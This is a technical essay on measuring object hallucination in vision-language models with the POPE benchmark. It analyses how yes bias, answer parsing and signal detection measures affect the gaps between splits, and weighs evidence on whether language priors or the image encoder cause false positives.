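However many scores a paper reports for a POPE split, they all come from two rates. One is the *hit rate*, $H$, which is the share of positives that get a "yes", and the other is the false-positive rate, $F$. Half of the questions in each split are positives, so the usual scores are:

| Score | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | $(1+H-F)/2$ |
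| Precision | Share of "yes" answers that are right | $H/(H+F)$ |
| Recall | Share of positives that get a "yes" | $H$ |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | $2H/(1+H+F)$ |
| Yes rate | Share of all questions that get a "yes" | $(H+F)/2$ |

(Li and colleagues describe precision and recall as the shares of "yes" and "no" questions that a model gets right, but their published numbers follow the standard definitions in the table.)

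Because the splits share their positives, any difference between them in accuracy, precision, F1 or yes rate should come from the false-positive rate, $F$. When $F$ rises from one split to another, accuracy falls by half the increase and the yes rate rises by the same amount. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random split to 74.4% on the adversarial one, and its yes rate rose from 55.2% to 69.0%, both because its false-positive rate rose.

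These are the rates for all five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, calculated from their published accuracy and recall:

| Model | Hit rate | False positives, random | False positives, popular | False positives, adversarial | Split gap in points (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 93–94% | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% | 28.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 82–83% | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 23.1 |
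| LLaVA | 99.8–99.9% | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 7.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 99.3–99.5% | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 5.1 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |

The last three models answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in every split, so the gaps between their splits measured almost nothing. MultiModal-GPT answered "no" once in 9,000 questions. LLaVA accepted 91% of the random objects, so its gap could be at most nine points. Its small gap doesn't show that it resisted expected objects, since it correctly rejected 136 of the 1,500 random objects and only 25 of the adversarial ones.

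*HallusionBench* (2023), a benchmark of misleading questions about images, has two measures of yes bias. One is the yes rate minus the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". The other is the share of a model's wrong answers that are "yes". Both are useful within a split, but they rise whenever a model says "yes" to more of the absent objects it expects, so an increase from one split to the next isn't evidence of a general yes bias. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses the rise in yes rate from the random to the adversarial split to measure susceptibility to co-occurrence priors. When both splits share the same positive questions, this rise is half the split gap.

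### Yes bias doesn't cancel out

A yes bias affects both the random and the expected objects, but subtracting one false-positive rate from the other does not remove it. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) shows this most clearly, by changing only how the answers are read.

A language model scores every entry in its vocabulary, and "Yes" with a capital and a space before it is a different entry from "yes". LLaVA-1.5 began all 9,000 of its answers with the capitalised, spaced form of "yes" or "no". Jayakumar and Thilak read these answers correctly, then tried a second method that compares the scores of the lower-case, unspaced forms, which the model never produced. On the adversarial split, the second method counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes".

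| How the answers were read | Yes rate, adversarial | False positives, random | False positives, adversarial | Split gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forms the model produced | 45% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 9.3 points |
| Two forms it never produced | 76% | 32.7% | 56.1% | 23.4 points |

The gap more than doubled, although the model and its answers were the same. Jayakumar and Thilak couldn't establish whether any published result used the faulty method. They found that six papers report adversarial F1 scores between 73.5 and 82.1 for this model before any correction, and that none describes its method for reading the answers. Differences in prompts or numerical precision could also explain the spread. Whatever the cause, comparing split scores from different papers is unsafe.

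Training can have a similar effect. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and raised its yes rate on the adversarial split from 43% to 62%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on the random split, hardly changed on the popular one and fell by 4.8 on the adversarial one. If its subsets of 444 questions share their positives, as the full splits do, the split gap widened by 14.8 points. The training may mostly have made the model readier to say yes, so the wider gap alone doesn't show that it strengthened the model's associations between objects.

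### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, from psychology, is one way to allow for this. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models and describes an observer who says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In a POPE question, the evidence would be whatever inside the model favours the object's presence. It varies from question to question, but its average is higher when the object is present.

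*Sensitivity*, or $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread. The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so $z(50\%)=0$, $z(16\%)\approx-1$ and $z(2.3\%)\approx-2$. A model that can't tell present from absent objects has a $d'$ of 0. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses $d'$ to test whether models can recognise individual animals, gives balanced accuracies of 69%, 84% and 93% for $d'$ values of 1, 2 and 3. These figures apply when the threshold is at the midpoint. A negative $c$ means that the model leans towards "yes".

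The same step in $z$ can change the false-positive rate by very different amounts. Going from −2 to −1 raises it by about 14 points, and going from −1 to 0 raises it by 34. A model with a low threshold will therefore show a larger split gap than a strict model even if expected objects shift the evidence equally in both. The two ways of reading LLaVA-1.5's answers give gaps of 9.3 and 23.4 points, which become 0.73 and 0.60 in $z$ units. Near the other end of the scale, the 2023 version of LLaVA and InstructBLIP had gaps of 7 and 28 points, which become 0.79 and 0.84 in $z$ units.

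Two of the models that Neuhaus and Hein tested make a good worked example. These are their scores on POPE's original labels:

| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 1,500 | 1,439 | 1,195 |
| False positives out of 1,500, random | 107 | 10 |
| False positives out of 1,500, popular | 319 | 46 |
| False positives out of 1,500, adversarial | 506 | 64 |
| Split gap in percentage points | 26.6 | 3.6 |
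| $z(F)$, random | −1.47 | −2.47 |
| $z(F)$, adversarial | −0.42 | −1.72 |
| Split gap in $z$ units | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| $d'$, random | 3.21 | 3.30 |
| $d'$, adversarial | 2.16 | 2.55 |

InternVL's gap is more than seven times PaliGemma2's in percentage points, but 1.4 times as large in $z$ units. On the random split, the two models distinguish present from absent objects about equally well and differ mainly in their tendency to answer "yes".

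If InternVL's threshold were strict enough that it accepted random objects as rarely as PaliGemma2 does, its $z(F)$ on the adversarial split would be about $-2.47+1.05=-1.42$, a false-positive rate of just under 8%. Its gap would be about 7 points instead of 26.6, and it would recognise 77% of the positives instead of 96%. If the theory's assumptions hold, most of the apparent contrast between the two models comes from their thresholds.

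F1 doesn't show any of this. Ranked by F1 among 17 models, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO is third on the random split and last on the adversarial split, while PaliGemma2-3B is fifteenth on the random split and fifth on the adversarial split. A model that tends to say "yes" gets a high F1 when nearly all absent objects are easy to reject, but a low F1 when many are hard to reject.

The formulas fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. A common remedy is to replace the rate $x/n$, where $x$ is the number of "yes" answers out of $n$, with $(x+0.5)/(n+1)$. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* does this for every rate. The corrected $d'$ is finite but still unstable. For example, MultiModal-GPT has a $d'$ of 0 on the popular and adversarial splits and 0.31 on the random split, and the whole difference comes from its single "no".

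### Two explanations for the same false positives

It is tempting to read the fall in InternVL's $d'$ from 3.21 to 2.16 as a loss of sensitivity, meaning that the model finds it harder to see that expected objects are absent. But its criterion also falls, from −0.14 to −0.66, which would mean that it has become readier to say "yes". Both changes come from the same false positives. Since $z(H)$ is the same in both splits,

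$$\text{fall in }d'=z(F_{\text{adversarial}})-z(F_{\text{random}})\qquad\qquad \text{fall in }c=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(F_{\text{adversarial}})-z(F_{\text{random}})]$$

When the hit rate is fixed, the criterion falls by exactly half as much as $d'$, whatever the cause. The same problem arose in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from pairs they had been given. The models recognised every pair they had generated, which fixed the hit rate, and the paper concludes that neither measure could distinguish sensitivity from bias.

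A co-occurrence prior lowers the model's threshold for answering "yes" to expected objects, so a vague shape is enough for it to report a cup in a kitchen but not on a ski slope. With a perceptual failure, the threshold is the same everywhere, but the model reports more absent cups in kitchens because kitchens contain more things that look like cups.

Lowering the threshold by 0.75 has the same effect on the false-positive rate as raising the average evidence by 0.75. No formula that uses only POPE's hits and false positives can distinguish these two changes.

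Positives sorted by how expected they are would help. In this invented example, the model accepts 10% of unexpected absent objects and 90% of unexpected present ones:

| Explanation | Unexpected, absent | Expected, absent | Unexpected, present | Expected, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for expected objects | 10% | 30% | 90% | 98% |
| Absent expected objects look more like present ones | 10% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

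The false positives are identical, but a lower threshold also raises the hit rate for expected objects. POPE doesn't sort its positives by how expected they are. A researcher with a model's answer to each question could do so afterwards by calculating each positive's PMI with the other objects in the photograph. The result would be rough, because most objects in real photographs fit their surroundings and expected objects may be easier or harder to see for other reasons. The researcher would also have to remove the many mislabelled positives.

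Li and colleagues checked whether POPE's answers reflect what models perceive by comparing them with the models' captions, but this doesn't settle the matter either. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only 5 of 1,445. This is good evidence that a model's "no" answers agree with its captions. But a model could report an absent cup in both its answer and its caption, either because of a language prior or because it mistook a jar for a cup.

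Sorted positives would still not show whether a bias lies in perception or in the response. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this limit in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. They simulated observers who judged whether lines of 5 and 7 cm were "long". The tails added 13% to the perceived length or took 13% off, and the threshold for answering "long" stayed at 6 cm. The measured criterion changed and $d'$ did not, even though the simulated illusion was entirely perceptual.

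Something similar could happen in a vision-language model. If a kitchen scene makes the encoder represent every vague shape as more like a cup, whether or not it is one, hits and false positives both rise. The same pattern would appear if the language model had a lower threshold for reporting cups in kitchens. Sorted positives could therefore provide evidence of a co-occurrence prior, but couldn't show whether it was a language prior.

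Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (1998) repeated a well-known experiment in which people were better at detecting objects that suited the scene. The advantage disappeared both when the study controlled for response bias and when it used a forced choice. But in online experiments with 300 people, Spaak, Peelen and de Lange (2023) found that people perceived objects that suited the scene *less* well, including in a task designed to be free of bias. A forced choice for models could offer two equally expected objects, only one of them present, so that an equal readiness to accept both couldn't decide the answer.

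### Using the scores behind the answers

A "yes" at 51% probability and a "yes" at 99% count the same in all of the measures above. Many open models give access to the probabilities, and a more informative score for each question is the log-odds,

$$s=\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

A researcher can then measure how well the model separates positives from negatives without choosing a threshold. The usual statistic is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. A yes bias that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC. The AUC also doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice* compares measures for two-choice experiments with confidence ratings and finds that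 those based on areas are the most consistent.

If the assumptions behind $d'$ held, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO would have an AUC of about 98.8% on the random split and 93.7% on the adversarial split, and PaliGemma2-3B would have about 99.0% and 96.4%, respectively. Calculating AUC from the models' actual scores might give different values and would help test those assumptions.

AUC can't separate the two explanations, because a readiness to accept expected objects and a resemblance to something in the picture both raise those objects' scores relative to the shared positives. Calculating AUC separately for each class would help in part. For questions about cars, it would compare photographs that contain a car with photographs that don't, so a constant readiness to say "yes" to cars would cancel out, but a readiness that depends on the rest of the scene would remain.

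AUC is better than raw log-odds for comparing models because it depends only on the order of the scores, while the scale of log-odds can vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models judge texts, found that the spread of log-odds among texts of the same class was between 0.21 and 0.53 in base models and between 0.61 and 2.89 after further training. A gap of one unit between splits would therefore be large for the base models but could be trivial for the further-trained ones. The same study tested the central assumption of signal detection theory, that changing a model's response bias leaves its sensitivity unchanged, and found it approximately true. Because the study used only judgements of text, the assumption needs its own test for questions about images, perhaps with prompts that encourage more or less caution.

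Jayakumar and Thilak recommend comparing the highest score among all forms of "yes" with the highest among all forms of "no", using each model's own vocabulary. When they applied a list of these forms made for LLaVA-1.5 to two models with different vocabularies, F1 fell to zero. Searching the written answer for "yes" or "no" gave the correct result for most models, but InstructBLIP got an F1 of 66.7 on every split because the search found the word in the wrong place. A model that always answers "yes" gets the same F1, so the error could easily pass for a real result.

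(The positives are another useful check. LLaVA-1.5 had 1,191 hits on both the random and popular splits and 1,174 on the adversarial one. InstructBLIP's recall in 2023 was also identical on the first two and slightly lower on the third. The misspelt "imange" in some adversarial questions may be the cause, since it would affect positives as well as negatives.)

### Margins of error

With 1,500 negatives in each split, simple formulas give a 95% margin of about 2.7 points for InternVL's gap of 26.6 points and about 1.1 points for PaliGemma2's gap of 3.6 points. In $z$ units, the difference between their gaps is 0.29, with a margin of about 0.27. This difference is much less certain because PaliGemma2's random rate depends on ten answers.

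These formulas treat every question as independent, which isn't right, because each photograph supplies three negatives to each split. A dark or cluttered photograph may cause several errors at once, so 1,500 questions contain less information than 1,500 separate photographs would. On the other hand, the same photographs appear in both splits, and a photograph that causes errors in both adds less noise to the difference. A bootstrap that resamples whole photographs allows for both effects:

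1. Draw 500 photographs at random from the original 500, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each one drawn, include all of its questions from every split.
3. Calculate the split gap, in percentage points and in $z$ units, and the AUC for each split.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

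To compare two models, the researcher should use the same bootstrap resamples for both and record the difference between their scores on each one. The interval wouldn't include uncertainty from the choice of classes. If much of the gap between the models comes from dining tables, the interval may be narrow because every resample contains many of them, even though other classes would give a different answer. Results for each class, or a second bootstrap that resamples classes, would show whether this is happening.

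### Are the splits saturated?

Neuhaus and Hein suggest that POPE's random negatives are saturated, meaning that models make too few errors on them for the split to be informative. Eight of their 17 models accepted at most 24 of the 1,500 random objects. On the adversarial split, false positives still ranged widely, from 64 to 506.

Split-by-split POPE scores for models released in 2026 don't seem to have been published. The most recent ones available are for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from 2025, in *To See or To Please*, which used 200 questions per split. The false-positive rates below follow from the published accuracy and yes rates:

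| Model | Hit rate | False positives, random | False positives, popular | False positives, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85% | 1% | 8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83% | 0% | 7% | 20% |

The random split is clearly saturated for these models. The adversarial split isn't, although some of the false positives on it are probably label errors. The hit rates may also be close to the meaningful maximum. Some of POPE's positives are mislabelled and others are ambiguous, so a model that was always right would say "yes" to between 77% and 91% of them, depending on how it treated the ambiguous ones.

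*To See or To Please* notes that the larger model does worse than the smaller one on POPE, and attributes this to the adversarial split. The difference on that split is five answers out of 100, with a margin of error of about ten, so it could easily be chance.

When the random rate is near zero, the split gap in percentage points almost equals the adversarial rate, and the gap in $z$ units depends on one or two answers. With the usual correction, Qwen3-VL-32B's gap is 1.75 $z$ units, and one false positive on the random split would have reduced it to 1.34. More random negatives would give a steadier baseline. POPE uses only three of the 70 or more classes that are absent from a typical photograph, so asking about all of them would give over 35,000 random negatives from the same 500 images.

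## Whether a gap between splits shows reliance on language priors

Researchers commonly take a gap between POPE's splits as a sign that a model relies on language priors. In *Not Blind but Silenced*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the adversarial split as targeting this reliance. They argue that the model retains visual information but its language model's priors override it. *To See or To Please* treats the same kind of gap as susceptibility to co-occurrence priors. This is a weaker claim because it doesn't specify which part of the model holds those priors.

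A gap between splits shows that a model relies on expectation only if expectation causes the gap, rather than some other difference between expected and random objects. It shows reliance on language priors only if the expectation also comes from the language model.

### The argument from HalluScope

Khayatan and colleagues make the most careful case for blaming language priors, because they try to check each model's vision separately. HalluScope has four questions about each image. Three are about a present object, a random absent object and an expected absent object. The fourth falsely presupposes that the expected absent object is there, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" for the baseball photograph.

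These are the percentages of correct answers for the subset based on COCO's labels. An answer to the last kind of question is correct if it doesn't accept that the object is there.

| Model | Present | Random absent | Expected absent | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
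| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The models' scores drop by 8 to 38 points on absent objects that would be expected in the scene. Khayatan and colleagues attribute this drop to learned co-occurrence rather than vision, because the models do well on present objects and on absent ones chosen at random. They also find that the models do worse still when the question presupposes the object, and take this as a sign that a prompt's wording can be an even stronger influence.

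### Questions that presuppose the object

There is fairly good evidence that wording affects the model's answers. When asked directly whether the expected object was present, LLaVA-1.5 correctly said no for 54.6% of the images, but when a question presupposed the object, it rejected the presupposition for only 6.3%. For at least 48.3% of the images, therefore, it answered the direct question correctly but went along with the false presupposition. Both questions were about the same object in the same photograph, so poor visibility can't explain the difference.

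It is less clear whether expecting an object makes a model more likely to accept a question that presupposes it. HalluScope has no presupposition questions about random objects, such as one asking what is written on a statue in the baseball photograph. A model might accept those just as often. The scores may also be too high, because GPT-5 mini judged the answers, and its published instructions include the answer and the object's name but not the question. If a model answered a question about a cap with only a team's name, it would be accepting that the cap was there, but the judge could count the answer as a rejection.

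Fine-tuning results from the same study suggest that the two kinds of error are at least partly separate. Training Qwen2-VL to prefer answers that fit the image raised its score on false presuppositions from 58.0% to 82.8%, averaged over the subsets based on COCO's labels and on Florence-2. Its score on expected absent objects hardly changed (85.3% before, 84.8% after). POPE's questions don't presuppose anything, so errors on false presuppositions can't explain the gap between its splits.

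### Good vision for easy objects

The inference about vision depends on the present and random objects being about as hard to judge as the expected absent ones, but they are probably easier. The present objects should be fairly conspicuous, because HalluScope only counts an object as present if its detector finds it. A model could also guess many of them from the rest of the scene, as with the baseball bat.

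Random absent objects are easy for a reason other than language priors: they take less visual search to rule out. An elephant in a kitchen would be obvious at a glance, but someone could miss a spoon without checking every counter.

Expected objects are also more likely to resemble something in view. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) finds that when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates an object, the parts of the image it attends to often look somewhat like that object. In one case, the model reported a television while attending to a microwave, which also has a glass panel and a frame. In another, it reported apples in a picture of bananas. Apples and bananas are both fruit and often appear together, so this error could come from resemblance, expectation or both.

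A rough calculation shows how much of the gap such difficulties could explain. Suppose that expectation plays no role, and that a share $q$ of the expected absent objects are hard to rule out visually. The model accepts these hard objects at a rate $h$, and accepts the others as often as random objects. Then

$$F_{\text{expected}}=qh+(1-q)F_{\text{random}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{F_{\text{expected}}-F_{\text{random}}}{h-F_{\text{random}}}$$

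To explain LLaVA-1.5's whole gap, $q$ would have to be 40% even if the model accepted every hard object, and 89% if it accepted half of them. It seems unlikely that nine in ten of the expected objects are so hard to judge, so visual difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For Qwen2-VL, the shares are only 11% and 23%. Its gap could arise without any prior if about a quarter of the expected objects were hard to see or resembled something in the picture.

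The question wording could also contribute. HalluScope draws each question from seven templates, one of which asks whether the image *could* include the object. "Yes" is a defensible answer to that question for a baseball cap at a baseball game, but HalluScope counts it as wrong. If the templates are equally common, this one makes up 14% of the questions, slightly more than Qwen2-VL's false-positive rate of 13.2% on expected objects. The template is unlikely to account for all of Qwen2-VL's errors, but separate scores for each template would show how many come from it.

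### Two places for the same expectation

Even if expectation causes most of the gap, the expectation needn't come from the language model. POPE's questions name only one object. A language model given only the question "Is there a chair in the image?" would have to give the same answer for every photograph. It might still show a gap on POPE, because most questions in the adversarial split are about common classes and the model might say "yes" more readily to common words. But it couldn't say "yes" to chairs more often for dining rooms than for ski slopes unless it also received visual features that carried some information about the scene.

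The language model might have learned from text that tables go with chairs, or the image encoder might already represent a table as if it had chairs around it, because most tables in its training photographs did. The model would answer "yes" in both cases when asked about an absent chair, but only the first would involve a language prior.

*SHIELD* (2025) attributes the problem to the encoder. It argues that CLIP-based encoders overemphasise visual patterns that are frequent in their training data and represent dominant objects even when the input is meaningless. A bias that doesn't depend on the input would raise false positives for common objects in every scene. It could widen POPE's gap, but it wouldn't explain why a model reports an absent toaster more often in kitchen images than in street images.

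### CLIP without a language model

The obvious way to look for a prior in the encoder is to test the encoder alone. CLIP can't answer questions, but it can score how well an image matches a sentence. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, used these scores to test whether CLIP prefers true captions to false ones. Their benchmark, OHD-Caps, has 500 test images from each of three collections: COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. For each image:

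1. The segmentation model SEEM lists the objects present.
2. POPE's rules supply three random, three popular and three adversarial absent objects.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the true caption to include one, two or all three objects from one rule. There are seven such combinations for each rule, so this gives 21 false captions.
4. GPT-4 writes six more captions by removing one or two of the objects present, or by changing other details if those objects aren't in the caption.
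5. CLIP passes if it gives the true caption a higher score than all 27 others.

A random guess would pass 3.6% of the time. A common version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, passed 19.0% of the time, and the higher-resolution version used in LLaVA-1.5 passed 23.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP is prone to object hallucination even without a language model attached.

The pass mark makes CLIP look worse than it is. If the 27 comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right 94% of the time would pass only 19% of the time. Many of the captions share an inserted object, so the comparisons aren't independent, and CLIP's accuracy on each comparison is probably lower than 94%, though it could still be far above 19%.

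Some failures aren't object hallucinations. For example, one true caption describes a person on a snowboard, and the version without the person says that a snowboard glides down the slope. The shorter caption leaves out the person but doesn't mention any absent object.

Liu and colleagues report one score for all the OHD-Caps captions together, so the published results don't show whether CLIP has more trouble with adversarial objects than with random ones. This is the main limitation of the results as evidence about expectation. Scoring the three sets of seven captions separately would measure the gap between splits in CLIP.

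The task also tests CLIP's text encoder, which compresses a whole caption into one list of numbers. Adding "with a backpack" may change that list very little, so CLIP could score the wrong caption higher even if its image features showed clearly that there was no backpack. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) argues that the vision encoder's limitations aren't necessarily the only cause of object hallucination, and proposes a finer-grained version of the CLIP score.

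*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* does give results for each split. It tests CLIP with short sentences that name one object. It also tests LLaVA's language model without the image, by giving it a written list of the objects present. These are the accuracies:

| System | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 83.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
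| LLaVA-7B | 87.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.3% | 88.3% | 84.3% |
| Language model from LLaVA-7B, with a list of objects | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Language model from LLaVA-13B, with a list of objects | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

LLaVA-13B's accuracy falls by seven points from the random to the adversarial split, while CLIP's doesn't fall. This is the best available evidence that the gap arises after the encoder. However, CLIP did worst on random objects, which should be the easiest. Something other than the difficulty of the objects may be affecting its scores, so it is risky to rely on CLIP's lack of a gap until someone explains this pattern.

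The language model also has almost no gap between splits when it receives a list of objects. The study takes this as evidence that the encoder or the connector is the main source of hallucination. But the list comes from the same COCO labels as the correct answers, so the language model only has to check whether a word is on it, and even a strong prior would rarely change the answer. The prior could still matter in normal use, when the language model receives ambiguous visual features. The table is therefore compatible with a gap that arises only when weak evidence from the encoder combines with the language model's prior.

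The connector is another possible source. In the same study, simple classifiers identified objects almost as well from LLaVA-13B's image features after the connector as before it. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.8%. But the connector's output had almost no similarity to the language model's representations of matching captions, and the study suggests that this poor alignment causes some hallucinations. That doesn't necessarily follow, because LLaVA's training also teaches the language model to use the connector's output, whether or not it resembles words.

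Jayakumar and Thilak compared CLIP's scores for objects that LLaVA-1.5 had accepted as present on the adversarial split. A correctly accepted object had a higher score than a wrongly accepted one only about 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They suggest that CLIP has learned the same associations that the adversarial split uses. But LLaVA uses CLIP's features, so the absent objects it accepted are likely to be ones that CLIP scores highly. Random objects that LLaVA wrongly accepted might have similar scores, so the result doesn't show that co-occurrence is responsible for the small difference in scores.

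### Evidence against the language model

*NoLan* reaches the opposite conclusion from *SHIELD* and attributes the errors to the language model. Its first piece of evidence is that CLIP correctly answered 83.0% of the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong on POPE's random split. The paper argues that if the encoder's answer was right, the error must have arisen later.

This argument looks much weaker once one works out which questions they were. The paper also gives CLIP's precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) on them. Let $\pi$ be the share of these questions that are about present objects. CLIP missed $0.017\pi$ of the total, and its precision implies false positives of $0.191\pi$. Therefore

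$$1-0.017\pi-0.191\pi=0.830\qquad\text{so}\qquad\pi\approx0.82$$

In about 82% of its errors, LLaVA failed to recognise an object that was there. Jayakumar and Thilak found a similar pattern when they ran LLaVA-1.5 on the random split, where it missed 309 present objects and wrongly accepted only 43 absent ones.

| LLaVA-1.5's error | Share of errors | How often CLIP was right |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a present object | 82% | 98% |
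| Accepted an absent object | 18% | 15% |

CLIP answered "yes" to nearly everything in this set. Always answering "yes" would have been right 82% of the time, only slightly less often than CLIP. On object hallucinations in the strict sense, CLIP made the same mistake as LLaVA about 85% of the time. This removes the main reason for thinking that the encoder had detected the objects' absence. It doesn't prove that the encoder caused those mistakes, because a different threshold for CLIP's scores would give different answers.

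*NoLan* also compares the probabilities LLaVA gives to answers with those its language model gives for the same question without the image. The two sets of probabilities were closer when LLaVA was wrong (average divergence 0.46) than when it was right (1.20). A divergence of zero means they are identical. The paper concludes that the language model's priors dominate the wrong answers.

Uncertainty could produce the same result. On the adversarial split, Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5's scores for "yes" and "no" differed by 2.07 on average when it correctly answered "yes", but by only 0.70 when it wrongly did. If the answer without an image is also uncertain, any uncertain answer with the image will be close to it, whatever caused the uncertainty. Without the image, the language model also has no information about the scene, so this comparison can detect a general tendency to answer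 "yes" or "no" for a given word, but not an expectation that depends on the scene.

Jayakumar and Thilak found only a small difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", and found that LLaVA-1.5 paid slightly more attention to the image when it was wrong. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong prior simply overrides clear visual evidence. Attention doesn't show how a model uses what it attends to, but these errors look more like near-ties between the two answers than failures to attend to the image.

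*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) locates the bias in the "LM head", the last step in the language model, which converts its internal state into a score for each possible next word. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states were more than 95% accurate at detecting whether an object was present, even when the researchers had masked it in the image. Yet when the model wrote captions, the LM head gave higher scores to absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture.

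The classifier result is good evidence that information about the objects reaches the language model. It doesn't show that the model can use it, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples to pick it out. The word scores also don't show that the bias begins in the LM head. If the encoder or an earlier layer had already made the internal state slightly more like the one a picture with a laptop produces, the LM head would give "laptop" a higher score even if it had no bias of its own.

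*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* attributes 80% of changes in hallucinations to "visual bias" and only 8.6% to language priors. These estimates come from adding enough noise to an image to remove most of the visual information. But the noise also hides the objects that would make another object seem likely. If a hallucinated chair disappears when the picture becomes too noisy to show the table, the model may have misread a shape, or it may have expected a chair because it saw a table. The 80% could therefore include many errors caused by co-occurrence priors, in the language model or elsewhere.

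### Repairs don't locate the fault

Another approach is to change one part of the model and see whether hallucination decreases. Liu and colleagues trained CLIP to prefer true captions to the kind of false ones in OHD-Caps, then trained a new LLaVA-1.5 with the improved encoder. Khayatan and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5's encoder alone and fine-tuned only its language model. The table gives hit rates, false-positive rates and sensitivity before and after each change, calculated from the published scores:

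| Part changed | Test | Hits | False positives | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | POPE, COCO images | 93% → 87% | 21% → 10% | 2.2 → 2.4 |
| Encoder | POPE, Flickr30K images | 97% → 86% | 48% → 20% | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| Encoder | POPE, NoCaps images | 92% → 85% | 39% → 20% | 1.7 → 1.9 |
| Language model | HalluScope, expected absent objects | 95% → 84% | 42% → 19% | 1.8 → 1.9 |

Both changes cut false positives by about half or more. On that evidence alone, Liu and colleagues could blame the encoder and Khayatan and colleagues could blame the language model. But hits fell as well, and sensitivity changed very little in either case. Most of the improvement seems to come from a stricter threshold for saying "yes", which training can produce by changing either part. A successful repair therefore doesn't show where the original errors came from. (Liu and colleagues' scores aren't broken down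 by split, so they can't show whether the new encoder narrowed the gap.)

### Claims that the gap can support

If the labels are right and the expected and random objects are about equally common, a gap between the splits shows that a model's false positives depend on how well an absent object fits the scene. In the HalluScope results, LLaVA-1.5 accepted absent objects with high PMI about five times as often as random ones. This is useful whatever the cause, because it predicts the kind of object the model is likely to invent.

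To attribute the gap to a co-occurrence prior, a researcher must also rule out visual difficulty, for instance by varying the scene while keeping the visual evidence for the object the same. HalluScope's results make a prior likely for LLaVA-1.5, because visual difficulty alone doesn't convincingly explain such a large gap, but they are much less decisive for Qwen2-VL. Attributing the gap to a language prior also requires evidence about the separate parts of the model, and the existing evidence of that kind is contradictory.

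A small gap is also ambiguous. *To See or To Please* describes Qwen2.5-VL as well calibrated to what an image makes likely, but finds that the distribution of its answers hardly changed when it couldn't see the image. A model can therefore do well on expected but absent objects while making little use of the image. The paper argues that yes/no benchmarks can't detect this.

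## Adding controls that vary expectation and visual evidence separately

To show that expectation causes false positives, a tester has to change how expected an absent object is without changing how hard it is to rule out by eye. To show that poor vision causes them, the tester has to change that difficulty while keeping expectation fixed. Several benchmarks do part of this by adding questions or edited images to the usual test. A tester can start with the simplest control, which needs no new images.

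### Asking without the image

Without the image, a model's answer to "Is there a chair in the image?" shows only how likely it is to say "yes" to the word "chair". Any gap that remains between the splits comes from the words, not the scenes.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran POPE without images on seven open models, and accuracy fell to about 50%. A model that always gives the same answer also gets 50%, so the log-odds of "yes" are more informative. Without an image, they were close to zero. When the researchers restored the image but blacked out the object in question, the log-odds were still clearly positive. Most of the tendency to answer "yes" therefore came from the rest of the picture, whose effect a question-only baseline can't measure.

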